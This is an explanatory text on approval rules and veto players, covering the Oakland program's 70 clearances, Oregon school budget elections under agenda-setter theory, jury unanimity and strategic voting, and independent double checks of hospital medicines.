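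| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 | Clearances that bring the chance below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |

A program that needs 70 clearances, each with a 90 percent chance of approval, would get through about once in 1,600 attempts, even though an official with those odds would probably feel confident before each meeting. For the whole program to have a 90 percent chance, each clearance would need a chance of about 99.85 percent.

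This is the chance that every part of the program goes ahead. In Oakland, the chance that some of it would go ahead was much higher. The health centre did not need the airline's consent, and the refusal that ended the training scheme did not stop the Port from building its terminal. The calculation also counts every refusal as a failure, although some refusals stop bad projects.

### How seventy yeses can take four years

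Now suppose that nobody refuses. A third of the answers take one week, a third take three weeks and a third take six, which is not slow for a public body. The average is three and a third weeks. If each request has to wait for the previous answer, 70 requests take 233 weeks, or about four and a half years.

No official in this example delayed the program by more than six weeks, and each could truthfully claim to have supported it throughout. If these delays alone had made the 3,000 jobs arrive four and a half years late, Oakland's workers would have lost about 13,500 years of employment.

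Asking several people at once saves time, but less than one might expect, because each round ends only when the slowest answer arrives. Suppose the 70 clearances are requested in 30 rounds, twenty with two requests and ten with three, and each answer is equally likely to take one, three or six weeks. A round of two then lasts 4.4 weeks on average, and a round of three lasts 5.0. All 30 rounds take about 139 weeks, still more than two and a half years.

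Delay can also create new approval points. Building costs may rise while people wait, and someone must then agree to pay the difference. When the Port asked for another $5 million, for example, the EDA had to decide whether to provide it. Each new request also lets the parties reopen what they had settled, as the EDA did with the hiring plan.

The people who made the first agreements may leave as well. Eugene Foley, the official who had pushed the Oakland program hardest, left the agency later in 1966. A special task force was supposed to speed things up, but the EDA's staff in Washington apparently did not share its urgency. Miernyk found no evidence that the task force made any difference.

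### The replies by Bowen and Alexander

In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen answered that probability theory gives much more hopeful results when its assumptions are closer to what officials do. People who are refused usually ask again. If each attempt at a clearance has a 0.90 chance of success and the program's supporters may try three times, the probability that all three attempts fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Each clearance then has a 0.999 chance, and the chance of getting all 70 is 0.999^70, or about 0.93, so a program that was almost sure to fail with one attempt per clearance will probably succeed with three.

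Approvals also tend to be correlated. Suppose ten organisations hold seven clearances each, and each organisation decides once on the whole program, with a 0.90 chance of supporting it. Each clearance still has a 0.90 chance, but the program now depends on ten separate decisions instead of 70, so it gets through with probability 0.90^10, or about 0.35. Bowen suggested using this correlation by winning over early supporters whose approval makes others more willing to join.

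Supporters can also bundle clearances by putting several questions to an organisation as one package. In the example this gives the same 0.35, if an organisation is no more likely to refuse the package than a single question. But an organisation may refuse a whole package because it objects to one part. The Polish parliament treated all the laws of a session as one package, so an objection to a single tax cancelled the rest. Bowen's last tactic is to shrink the policy so that it needs fewer clearances. This avoids the danger, but supporters must give up part of what they wanted.

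In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined the original calculation and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions. Nobody had measured the probabilities, and the result is extremely sensitive to them. Raising the chance of each clearance from 0.90 to 0.99 makes the program almost 800 times as likely to succeed. An analyst could therefore choose a figure to show that federal programs nearly always fail or that half of them succeed. Alexander also found that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out policies.

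O'Toole has a related doubt about the book. He thinks Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and then fitted a theory to it. When they counted the 70 clearances, they already knew that the program had disappointed its founders. A single case cannot rule out that a successful program of the same size would have needed just as many.

These objections rule out using *p*^70 to forecast whether a program will survive, but they affect the time estimates much less. Allowing up to three attempts at each clearance raises the chance of success from 0.0006 to 0.93 and means about 78 requests on average instead of 70. At three and a third weeks each, those requests take 259 weeks, half a year longer than 70 would. Each attempt also uses staff time that could go to other work. Bundling saves time if an organisation can answer seven questions together faster than one by one.

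A program cannot always drop the organisations that slow it down. Alexander suggests that organisations may have to depend on one another to carry out a policy successfully. The EDA had money for buildings, but it needed the Port to put them up and an airline to employ people in them.

### What chance adds to the theory of veto players

Tsebelis's model does not involve chance, because the players know what they want. If every veto player prefers a proposal to the status quo, the proposal is in the winset and passes, whether there are three players or 70. Seventy players who all wanted the same thing would behave like one. In Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, by contrast, a 71st approver always makes success less likely, even one who fully agrees with the other 70.

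Which of these is the better guide depends on what a figure such as 0.90 means. It may only reflect an outsider's uncertainty about an approver whose view is already settled, with the outsider seeing a one in ten chance that the view is hostile. In that case Tsebelis's reasoning applies in full, and an approver whose preferences lie among those of the others (a case of absorption) is certain to agree whenever they do. This is the extreme case of Bowen's point that approvals tend to occur together.

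The figure may instead describe accidents, such as an official being too busy to read the file or misunderstanding a rule. In that case, every extra approver adds some risk and delay, even if they support the program.

Asking again helps only when a refusal was accidental rather than a settled objection. If each clearance has a one in ten chance of being refused at the first attempt, and one in ten of those refusals reflects a settled objection, then each clearance has a 1 percent chance of being permanently refused. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of obtaining all 70 clearances is at most 0.99^70, or about 0.49.

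World Airways firmly objected to the repayment clause because it did not want to risk having to return the money. The EDA could get the airline's signature only by changing the terms, however many times it asked. When it changed them, it gave up its best means of making sure the jobs would follow.

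## Oregon school budgets: who proposes and what a refusal leaves in place

In Oregon's school budget elections, the school district proposed an amount and voters could only accept or reject it. In many districts a rejection left too little money to run the schools, so people who wanted a modest budget had reason to vote for a large one.

It is hard to say how much extra money the districts got this way. The clearest evidence that they got some comes from 1987, when Oregon made the consequences of rejecting a budget much less drastic and districts found it harder to win approval for large budgets.

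### The agenda setter's advantage

Economists often assume that majority voting produces the budget preferred by the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ranked by their ideal budget. This is reasonable when proposals compete, because a proposal that is too large will lose to a smaller one. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines what happens when only one person or body can make a proposal. It assumes that this agenda setter wants the largest possible budget. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that their service deserves more money.

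Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and a refusal would leave 80 in place. A budget of 120 is as far from 100 as 80 is, so this voter will accept anything up to 120. If a refusal would leave only 40, the limit rises to 160. In general, if the voter's ideal is *m* and a refusal would leave a lower figure *r*, the limit is 2*m* − *r*. Everyone who wants more than the median voter will also accept a budget at that limit, so it passes.

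| Budget if voters refuse | Budget obtained by a setter who wants as much as possible | Budget obtained by a setter whose ideal is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 130 |
| 40 | 160 | 130 |
| 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | 130 |

These figures assume that voters dislike a budget that is 60 too high as much as one that is 60 too low. Parents who fear a school closure more than a high tax bill would accept an even larger budget.

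Voters who veto a proposal get the reversion point. With the bus subsidy, that was the existing policy, but in a school district it may be a closed school. If the reversion point is 0, the setter can obtain a budget of 200, which the median voter likes no better than having no school. Voters may therefore gain by giving up part of their veto. If the law let the setter spend 80 without voter approval, the setter could obtain at most 120, much closer to the 100 that the median voter wants.

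Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. The old bridge's condition should affect whether the town replaces it, but not how grand the replacement is. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters may approve a design grander than any of them wants.

Romer and Rosenthal were wary of "zero-base" budgeting for the same reason. A 1976 bill in the United States Congress would have required federal programmes to be reviewed from a starting point of zero at least every five years, to weed out the useless ones. They thought it could have the opposite effect on programmes that Congress was unwilling to lose. An agency that writes its own budget proposal can more easily get a large budget approved if a refusal would end the whole programme.

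### Oregon's 1916 formula

Oregon offered a good test of the model because reversion points varied widely and school officials could not choose them. Each district could levy a certain amount without a vote, but had to ask its voters every year if it wanted to spend more. Romer and Rosenthal describe this allowance, with some simplification, as a base set by the district's spending in 1916 and growing by 6 percent a year. By 1971 the allowance was almost 25 times the base, but many districts had a tiny base or none. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no base.

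Under the agenda-setter model, Oregon districts with a low base should have spent more on schools than otherwise similar districts with a higher one. If elections simply gave median voters what they wanted, the base, a figure from 1916, should have had no effect on spending half a century later.

In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that held budget elections for the 1971–72 school year. All of them eventually passed a budget, 69 at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. In rare cases elsewhere in Oregon, schools had closed for months after voters refused a budget, so the threat of closure was real.

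The researchers allowed for differences in family income, the share of the cost that a typical household would pay, and the number of schoolchildren per family. They found a break in proposed budgets at a reversion point of about $211 per student, which they interpret as the least a district needed to keep its schools open. Districts just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent.

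Voters' ignorance seems to have mattered even more. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and voters acted as if this money did not exist. They approved enough local tax to pay for the schools they wanted, and the state aid was added to that amount. Ladha and colleagues estimate that this raised proposed spending by about 30 percent.

Voters' ignorance of the aid also made a refusal look worse than it was. If they had taken the aid into account, nearly all the districts would have been above the $211 threshold. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extended the model to cases in which only the setter knows what a refusal would bring. Voters then have to treat the proposal as a clue to what would happen if they refused it. A superintendent who warns that the schools will close may be right or exaggerating to win a larger budget.

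### Doubts about the estimates

The 14.3 percent figure compares two groups of districts. It does not measure how far budgets exceeded what the median voter wanted. Nobody can observe the median voter's wishes directly, so researchers usually infer them from median incomes and house values. In *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) themselves doubt that this method works.

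The threshold is also uncertain. Ladha and colleagues inferred it from the budgets that districts proposed, not from the cost of running a school. At $211 it seems low, since the average first proposal was $957 per student including state aid.

Above the threshold, proposals rose by an estimated 14 percent or so for each doubling of the reversion point, whereas the simple model predicts that they should fall. Ladha and colleagues point out that the relationship could go either way if setters are unsure who will vote. That may be true, but a theory that allows both results is hard to refute. Another possible explanation is that people in places that spent heavily on schools in 1916 still cared more about them in 1971.

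The election results fit the model better. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would propose budgets that barely passed, and the typical first proposal won about 53.5 percent of the vote. But voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected that first proposal, so those setters had misjudged their voters or were willing to risk a defeat.

In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) examined Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986. They too concluded that large districts used low reversion points and implicit threats of closure to get more than the median voter wanted. Their support is useful because Romer and Rosenthal had worked on both the theory and the earlier tests. But Stevens and Mason found that large districts used almost every dollar of state aid to replace local taxes, whereas the earlier study by Ladha and colleagues had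 found that it all went into extra spending.

District size also seems to matter outside Oregon. Romer and colleagues studied 544 school districts in New York State in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter appeared to want. Superintendents of large districts may be more ambitious, but the researchers acknowledge that voters in large and small districts may also want different things. The Oregon results therefore do not show that every official who controls a proposal will seek the largest budget voters will approve.

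### The safety net of 1987

In May 1987, Oregon voters approved a measure that let a school district levy as much as voters had last approved, even if they rejected its new budget (Ballotpedia, *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*). After that, when voters refused a budget, the district kept the previous year's budget instead of falling back to a figure derived from 1916.

That autumn, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 students, were running on this "safety net", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Their schools stayed open, but many made cuts, and in some places supporters raised private money to bring back sports and other activities.

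In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared budget elections before and after the change and found that the safety net made it much harder for districts to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a refusal. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts in a single year, because the reversion rule changed at a known date while most other features of the districts changed little.

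The safety net did not let voters undo earlier increases. Suppose a district had used the threat of closure to get 160 from a median voter who wanted 100. Under the new rule, the budget stayed at 160 if voters refused an increase, and they could not vote for less unless the district proposed it. Inflation would slowly reduce what a frozen budget could buy, which might eventually harm schools in districts that had never asked for too much.

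### Who makes the offer

Tsebelis applies the same idea to veto players. Whoever makes the offer chooses their favourite among the proposals the others will accept. In the bus example, the players at 50 and 70 each have a veto, and both will accept any subsidy between 40 and 60 (the winset). If the player at 50 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the subsidy becomes 50. If the player at 70 makes it, the subsidy becomes 60.

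A veto therefore gives little control to someone who doesn't write the proposal. If a refusal left a budget of 40 in place, the Oregon voter who wanted 100 could block a budget of 170, but could not get 100 instead of 160.

Extra vetoes can reduce the setter's advantage and better protect the players who only react to proposals. If a third player at 45 must also agree, the player at 70 can obtain a subsidy of at most 50.

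Tsebelis argues that this makes the usual names for political systems misleading. In a presidential system, the legislature generally writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. In a parliamentary system, the government writes most bills and has procedural advantages that keep the final law close to its proposal. Tsebelis thinks presidents have less influence over legislation than the name "presidential" suggests, though they may dominate public debate, command the army and issue orders. As evidence, he points out that American presidents keep asking for a line-item veto, which would let them strike out parts of a bill.

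### Amendments and repeated offers

The setter's advantage depends on the "closed rule", under which others can approve or reject a proposal but not amend it. If any voter could amend the Oregon setter's proposal of 160, someone could propose 140, which a majority prefers, and someone else could then propose 120. On a single scale, only the median voter's ideal of 100 can survive every challenge, whatever the reversion point is. But amendments take time, and thousands of voters cannot easily draft a budget together. Romer and Rosenthal accept that a controlled agenda has the advantage of always producing a decision with little effort.

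A setter who can call another election after a defeat can risk asking for more. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) showed how a setter can exploit a series of elections when turnout is uncertain. The best strategy is to start with a high request, in case supporters turn out in large numbers, and to ask for a little less after each defeat.

Oregon's districts showed little sign of such a plan. Of the 42 that lost the first vote in 1971, 23 asked for less the second time, but only 10 of those cut their proposal by more than 2 percent. Another 16 proposed the same budget, and 3 asked for slightly more. Yet 25 of the 42 won the second vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that a defeat made closure seem more likely, which brought out parents and changed some opponents' minds. They cite a Michigan district where an identical budget passed at the second attempt after more women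 with school-age children voted. In 1977 Oregonians rejected a measure that would have limited districts to two such elections a year unless voters petitioned for more, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*.

Repeated proposals can be even more powerful in a legislature, where each one that passes becomes the new status quo. Suppose a chair and three members, A, B and C, share 100. The chair has 10, each member has 30, and the members decide by majority. The chair first proposes 35 each for A and B and nothing for C. A and B accept, which leaves the chair with 30. The next proposal gives B 36, C 1 and A nothing, and B and C accept. The last gives A 1, C 2 and B nothing, and A and C accept. The chair ends up with 97, even though a majority of the members gained from each vote.

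Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that, under broad conditions, the setter gets its favourite outcome even when voters look ahead and might be expected to refuse the first offer. The chair's plan would fail if every member had a veto, because C would refuse to give up 30 in the first round.

Approvers can also gain some influence by deciding in advance when they will refuse. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, describe an adviser who knows whether a mild or an aggressive policy is right. Each is equally likely to be right, but whichever is right, the adviser gains 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from no change. The policymaker gains 1 from the right policy and loses 3 from the wrong one. If the adviser always proposes the aggressive policy, the policymaker does best to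 refuse every time and gains nothing.

Suppose the policymaker promises to approve every mild proposal but only half of the aggressive ones, chosen at random. The adviser can then expect 1 from either proposal, so has no reason to lie. If the adviser is honest, the policymaker gains 0.75 on average. But this works only if the policymaker actually refuses half of the aggressive proposals, even though an honest adviser makes them only when they are right.

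## Unanimous juries: whether more approvers make fewer mistakes

Oregon's school officials and voters disagreed about how much to spend. Jurors in a criminal trial ideally want the same thing, to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but any of them can misjudge the evidence. In the United States, all the jurors must agree to convict someone of a serious crime. Since 1967, English courts have accepted ten votes out of twelve when a jury can't reach full agreement.

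Requiring more approvals prevents some mistakes and causes others, and it prevents far fewer when the approvers tend to make the same mistakes. A unanimity rule can also change how people vote, and in one well-known model it changes their votes so much that a unanimous jury convicts more innocent people than a majority would. Laboratory subjects voted roughly as the model predicted, but unanimity still led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

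### Requiring every approval or any one

A false approval lets a harmful action through, and a false refusal blocks a good one. In a trial, conviction is the action that needs approval, so convicting an innocent person is a false approval and acquitting a guilty one is a false refusal. (Economists often call these Type I and Type II errors, but they disagree about which is which.)

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; final version 1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging approvers who share a goal but make errors. In a "hierarchy", a proposal goes ahead only if every approver passes it. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough. They had in mind a bureaucracy for the first and a market for the second. An inventor turned down by one company can try another, but a state bureau's refusal may be final.

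Suppose each approver passes 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If two approvers must agree, 81 percent of good proposals pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 percent of bad ones do (0.2 × 0.2).

| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| All of three | 73% | 0.8% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
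| Any two of three | 97% | 10% |

If the approvers never made mistakes, Tsebelis's theory would apply, and a second approver with the same aims as the first would change nothing. Here the second approver stops four fifths of the bad proposals that the first let through, along with a tenth of the good ones. Requiring any two approvals out of three lets through fewer bad proposals and stops fewer good ones than a single approver does, because two people must make the same mistake to produce a wrong decision.

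Both two-person rules pass a proposal that both approvers like and refuse one that both dislike. They differ only on proposals with mixed reviews. Of 100 good proposals, 18 get a mixed review, and of 100 bad ones, 32 do. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and passing a bad one does as much harm as refusing a good one, it is better to require both approvals, because a proposal with a mixed review is more likely to be bad. If good proposals are twice as common as bad ones, 36 good ones get mixed reviews for every 32 bad ones, and it is better to require only one approval.

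These figures assume that each approver is equally strict under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz also considered approvers who choose how strict to be. In a hierarchy, an approver can be more lenient because a colleague will check the same proposal. A company in a market has to be stricter, since its approval is final and another company has already rejected some of the proposals it sees. Sah and Stiglitz found that, once approvers adjust in this way, a hierarchy might no longer block more bad proposals than a polyarchy. In one of their examples, the polyarchy did better when most proposals were bad.

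That leniency is a sensible response to the rule, but approvers may also check less carefully when they expect others to check. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* raises the possibility that adding a legislative chamber produces worse laws for this reason.

### When approvers make the same mistakes

Jurors hear the same witnesses, and officials often read the same file, so they can make the same mistakes. If all twelve jurors believe a lying witness, they protect the defendant no better than one juror would. Similarly, if one approver passes 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones, adding a second who always reaches the same conclusion leaves both percentages unchanged.

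Most cases lie in between. Suppose that 10 of every 100 bad proposals would fool any approver, and that each approver independently has a one in nine chance of passing each of the other 90. A single approver passes 20 of the 100. Two approvers who must both agree pass about 11, compared with 4 if all their errors were independent.

| Required approvers | Bad proposals passed, independent errors | Bad proposals passed, partly shared errors | Bad proposals passed, fully shared errors |
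|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

When errors are partly shared, no number of approvers can bring the share of bad proposals that pass below 10 percent. If false refusals are still independent, each added approver also blocks more good proposals. Ten required approvers would pass only 35 percent of the good proposals and would still pass all the well-disguised bad ones. A different kind of check, such as a laboratory test of something the witness said, might help more than any number of extra people looking at the same evidence.

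### Why a juror might vote against the evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if jurors are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. His result assumes that jurors vote for the verdict their own impression of the evidence supports. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, asked how jurors would vote if they also considered the situations in which their vote could change the verdict.

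Suppose a jury of three convicts only if all three jurors vote to convict, and otherwise acquits. Half of all defendants are guilty. Each juror has a private impression of the case, which is right 70 percent of the time, and wants to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence. The jurors don't talk to each other.

Suppose the first juror thinks the defendant is innocent and expects the other two to vote honestly. If either of them votes to acquit, the defendant goes free regardless, so the first juror's vote matters only if both vote to convict. That would mean both had an impression of guilt. With two impressions of guilt and one of innocence, the chance of guilt is 70 percent. The first juror should therefore vote to convict, despite believing that the defendant is probably innocent.

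The other two jurors can reason in the same way, but if everyone always voted to convict, nobody could infer from a vote what a juror had seen. The first juror would then have only their own impression to go on, and should vote to acquit. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's solution, jurors who have an impression of innocence sometimes vote to convict and sometimes to acquit.

In this example they do so 31 percent of the time. A juror's vote to convict is then about 1.53 times as likely when the defendant is guilty as when innocent. Two such votes multiply the odds of guilt by 1.53 × 1.53, or about 7/3. The first juror's own impression multiplies them by 3/7, which cancels the effect of the two votes, so that juror has no reason to prefer either vote.

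| Jury and rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Three jurors, two votes needed | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Three jurors, unanimity, honest votes | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Three jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| Six jurors, four votes needed | 7.0% | 25.6% |
| Six jurors, unanimity, honest votes | 0.1% | 88.2% |
| Six jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 18.6% | 48.5% |

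If jurors voted honestly, unanimity would protect the innocent very well, though it would free most of the guilty. Strategic voting undoes much of that protection. With three jurors, unanimity still convicts fewer innocent people than majority rule does, but with six it convicts more than twice as many as majority rule does.

Under unanimity, enlarging the jury from three to six makes wrongful convictions more common, because a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict, and in a larger jury more of those votes point to guilt. As the jury grows further, the share of innocent defendants it convicts rises towards 23 percent, and the share of guilty defendants it acquits falls only to 47 percent. If conviction instead requires a fixed share of the votes below 100 percent, both errors shrink towards zero as the jury grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later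 paper, uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the failure of unanimity to eliminate wrongful convictions, however large the jury. In this model, requiring more votes for conviction can lead to more wrongful convictions, even when the stricter rule is motivated by the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The 23 percent figure assumes that jurors convict whenever guilt is more likely than not, but courts require much more certainty. If jurors insist on being 90 percent sure, a very large unanimous jury in the same model convicts only about 0.5 percent of innocent defendants, but it acquits about 90 percent of guilty ones.

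### Jury decisions in the laboratory

The argument requires jurors to imagine everyone else voting to convict and work out what that would mean. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested whether people behave as if they do this. Groups of three or six had to decide which of two jars they were facing, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball, a clue that was right 70 percent of the time, as in the example above. The groups decided by majority or by unanimity, and everyone earned more if the group was right.

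If the mostly red jar stands for guilt, a blue ball is a sign of innocence. The theory predicts how often someone who has seen a blue ball will still vote to convict.

| Group and rule | Predicted votes to convict after a sign of innocence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority | 0% | 6% |
| Six people, majority | 0% | 21% |
| Three people, unanimity | 31% | 36% |
| Six people, unanimity | 65% | 48% |

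People voted against their own clue far more often under unanimity, and more often in the larger groups, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. It seems unlikely that many of them calculated probabilities. They may have sensed that a single vote to acquit would decide the verdict by itself, and preferred to leave the decision to the group.

The theory did worse at predicting the groups' decisions. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, whereas the theory predicts more in groups of six.

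Small departures from the predicted votes can explain the difference. Suppose that on a jury of six, those with a sign of innocence vote to convict 48 percent of the time instead of the predicted 65, and everyone with a sign of guilt votes to convict. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls from 18.6 percent to about 6.5 percent, because conviction requires all six votes. The chance of acquitting a guilty one rises from 48.5 percent to about 64. Under majority rule, where four votes are enough, the rate of wrongful conviction rises from 7 percent to about 25 if those with a sign of innocence vote to convict 21 percent of the time.

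Unanimity was safer for innocent defendants in the experiment, partly because people voted inconsistently and one stray vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction. The same inconsistency would let more guilty defendants go, so the result does not show that unanimity leads to fewer mistakes overall.

### Talking before the vote

Real jurors talk before they vote, and when they can't agree, the result is usually a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and the prosecution may try the case again. Coughlan (2000, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*) added mistrials and communication to the model and found conditions in which jurors do best to vote honestly. In those conditions, unanimity produced fewer errors than any other voting rule.

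The possibility of a mistrial changes the choice facing a lone holdout. In the three-person jury, suppose that an acquittal must also be unanimous and that a new jury with fresh impressions hears the case after each mistrial. If the jurors vote honestly, about 93 percent of the verdicts they eventually reach are correct. A juror who has an impression of innocence while the other two vote to convict can now choose between a conviction with a 70 percent chance of being right and a new trial with a 93 percent chance of ending correctly. Unless a new trial is very burdensome, the juror should vote to acquit. But 63 percent of trials in this example end without a verdict, too many for any court system to handle.

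Discussion can help jurors agree with fewer retrials. If all three have the same standard of proof, they can describe their impressions openly and then all vote for the verdict that most of the impressions support. In this example, they would convict 21.6 percent of innocent defendants and acquit 21.6 percent of guilty ones under either majority rule or unanimity. They would no longer vote strategically, but requiring all three votes would provide no extra protection.

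Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv proved a more general result in *Deliberative Voting* (2007). If people can communicate freely before voting, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of outcomes, because people who have agreed on a verdict can all vote for it, and no single defector can then change the result. Under unanimity, one person can block the agreement, so some of those outcomes may be impossible.

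The proof concerns only what could happen, so a group might still reach different decisions under different rules. But in a later experiment by Jacob Goeree and Yariv with groups of nine, the choice of rule made much less difference when members could chat freely than when they could not. In the experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, some groups held a straw poll before voting, and most people honestly reported what they had seen.

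Honest discussion is harder when jurors have different standards of proof. Suppose that two of three jurors would convict if they were 70 percent sure of guilt, and the third would need to be 90 percent sure. One of the less demanding jurors has an impression of innocence, and the other two jurors have impressions of guilt. If everyone is honest, the jurors put the chance of guilt at 70 percent, and the third refuses to convict. If the juror with the impression of innocence claims to have an impression of guilt, the third juror puts the chance at 93 percent and agrees to convict. Under majority rule, the two less demanding jurors could convict without deceiving anyone.

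*Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen came to think unanimity encourages discussion less than some people had supposed. But requiring unanimity does stop a majority from ending the discussion as soon as it has enough votes. A lone juror who has noticed something important can make the others listen, which matters more if they haven't already considered it.

### How many approvals to require

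Buchanan and Tullock's best voting rule balanced the harm from bad decisions against the time and effort of bargaining. When approvers share a goal, the main trade-off is between false approvals and false refusals. Let *H* be the total harm the bad proposals would do, divided by the total benefit of the good ones. If one proposal in ten is bad, and each bad one does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, *H* is 20 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 2.2.

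With the approvers from the first table, adding a second required approval loses 9 percent of the good proposals and stops 16 percent of the bad ones, so it is worth adding if *H* is more than 9/16, or about 0.56. A third loses another 8.1 percent of the good proposals and stops only 3.2 percent of the bad ones, so it is worth adding only if *H* is more than about 2.5. A fourth is worth adding only if *H* is more than about 11. Two required approvals are therefore best when *H* is 2.2.

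Shared errors make extra approvals harder to justify. In the example where a tenth of the bad proposals fool everyone, a third required approval is worth having only if *H* is more than about 8, because few bad proposals remain that another person could catch.

Adding approvers also takes time and money. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that if it took neither, and errors were independent, an organisation could get almost every decision right by enlarging the committee and choosing how many votes to require. The best number is usually short of unanimity. They find that a simple majority is best if the two kinds of error are equally likely and a proposal chosen at random would on average do neither good nor harm. A larger committee should require more votes, but the required number should rise by less than the number of members added.

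In the first table, for example, requiring any two of three approvers is better than requiring both of two if *H* is below 2.5, and requiring all three is better if *H* is above 2.5. The only reason to require two out of two is that a third approver takes extra work. Approvers can avoid some of this work by reviewing proposals in sequence. Out of 100 good and 100 bad proposals, the second approver has to examine only the 110 that the first one passed.

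Approvers may also care about their reputations. *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty* (Gratton and Morelli, 2021) compares a government with one veto player to a government with none. In the model, competent politicians propose good reforms and incompetent ones propose bad ones. A competent veto player can tell good reforms from bad. An incompetent one has to guess, and wants to look competent to voters.

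Suppose that half of all politicians are competent, a good reform is worth 5 to voters and a bad one is worth -2. Without a veto player, every reform passes and the average gain is 1.5. If voters rarely find out how a reform turned out, an incompetent veto player approves about half of proposed reforms. A quarter of the good reforms and three quarters of the bad ones then fail, and the average gain rises to about 1.63.

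If voters nearly always find out whether an approved reform was bad, the same veto player approves only about a quarter of proposals. The average gain then falls to about 1.44, less than with no veto player. Voters never see how a blocked reform would have worked, so refusing is safer for a veto player who can't tell good reforms from bad ones. Greater accountability can therefore make an approver too cautious.

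Gratton and Morelli find that a veto player always helps if a bad reform does at least as much harm as a good one does good. It also helps if politicians are mostly incompetent, since most reforms are then bad, or if nearly all are competent, since even a poor veto player then approves most reforms. The veto is most likely to do harm between these extremes, when good reforms do much more good than bad ones do harm. They suggest this is often true in an emergency, because doing nothing may be worse than making a mistake. They also quote Orfield, a scholar who complained in 1935 that two-chamber legislatures probably block at least two good measures for every poor one. If that is right, a second chamber is worth having only when a poor measure does more than twice as much harm as a good one does good.

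An unelected veto player who cares only about the public's welfare avoids the problem of reputation. In the example, the average reform is beneficial, so this person would approve any reform they couldn't judge, and the average gain would be 2. But if they believed that a bad reform did 6 units of harm instead of 2, they would refuse every reform they couldn't judge, and the average gain would fall to 1.25.

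## A required second signature: hospital medicines and European biometric checks

A second approver can only catch a mistake by looking for it. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Researchers who watched nurses in a Sydney children's hospital found that the first nurse almost always helped the second with what to look for.

Requiring a second signature for medicines made no clear difference to errors at the hospital. Two nurses who check separately catch more mistakes than one, but fewer than the calculation for independent approvers predicts. From December 2027 the European Union will require two people to confirm certain biometric matches separately. The hospital evidence suggests that, under a rule like this, two people can sign without both examining the match.

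### What makes a check independent

A nurse who checks a medicine compares it with the prescription to make sure the right patient gets the right drug and dose, at the right time and by the right route.

A double check by two nurses is independent if each works from the prescription without knowing what the other concluded. *Independent Double Checks* (Institute for Safe Medication Practices, 2019) describes a check that is not independent, in which a nurse holds up a syringe, says it contains 5 units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. Researchers call this a "primed" check because the colleague already knows what to expect.

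Suppose the first nurse misplaces the decimal point and draws up 5 ml instead of 0.5 ml. A colleague who works out the dose from the prescription will probably get a different answer. But if the colleague only has to confirm that the syringe holds 5 ml, they will correctly say yes, and the patient will get ten times the right dose.

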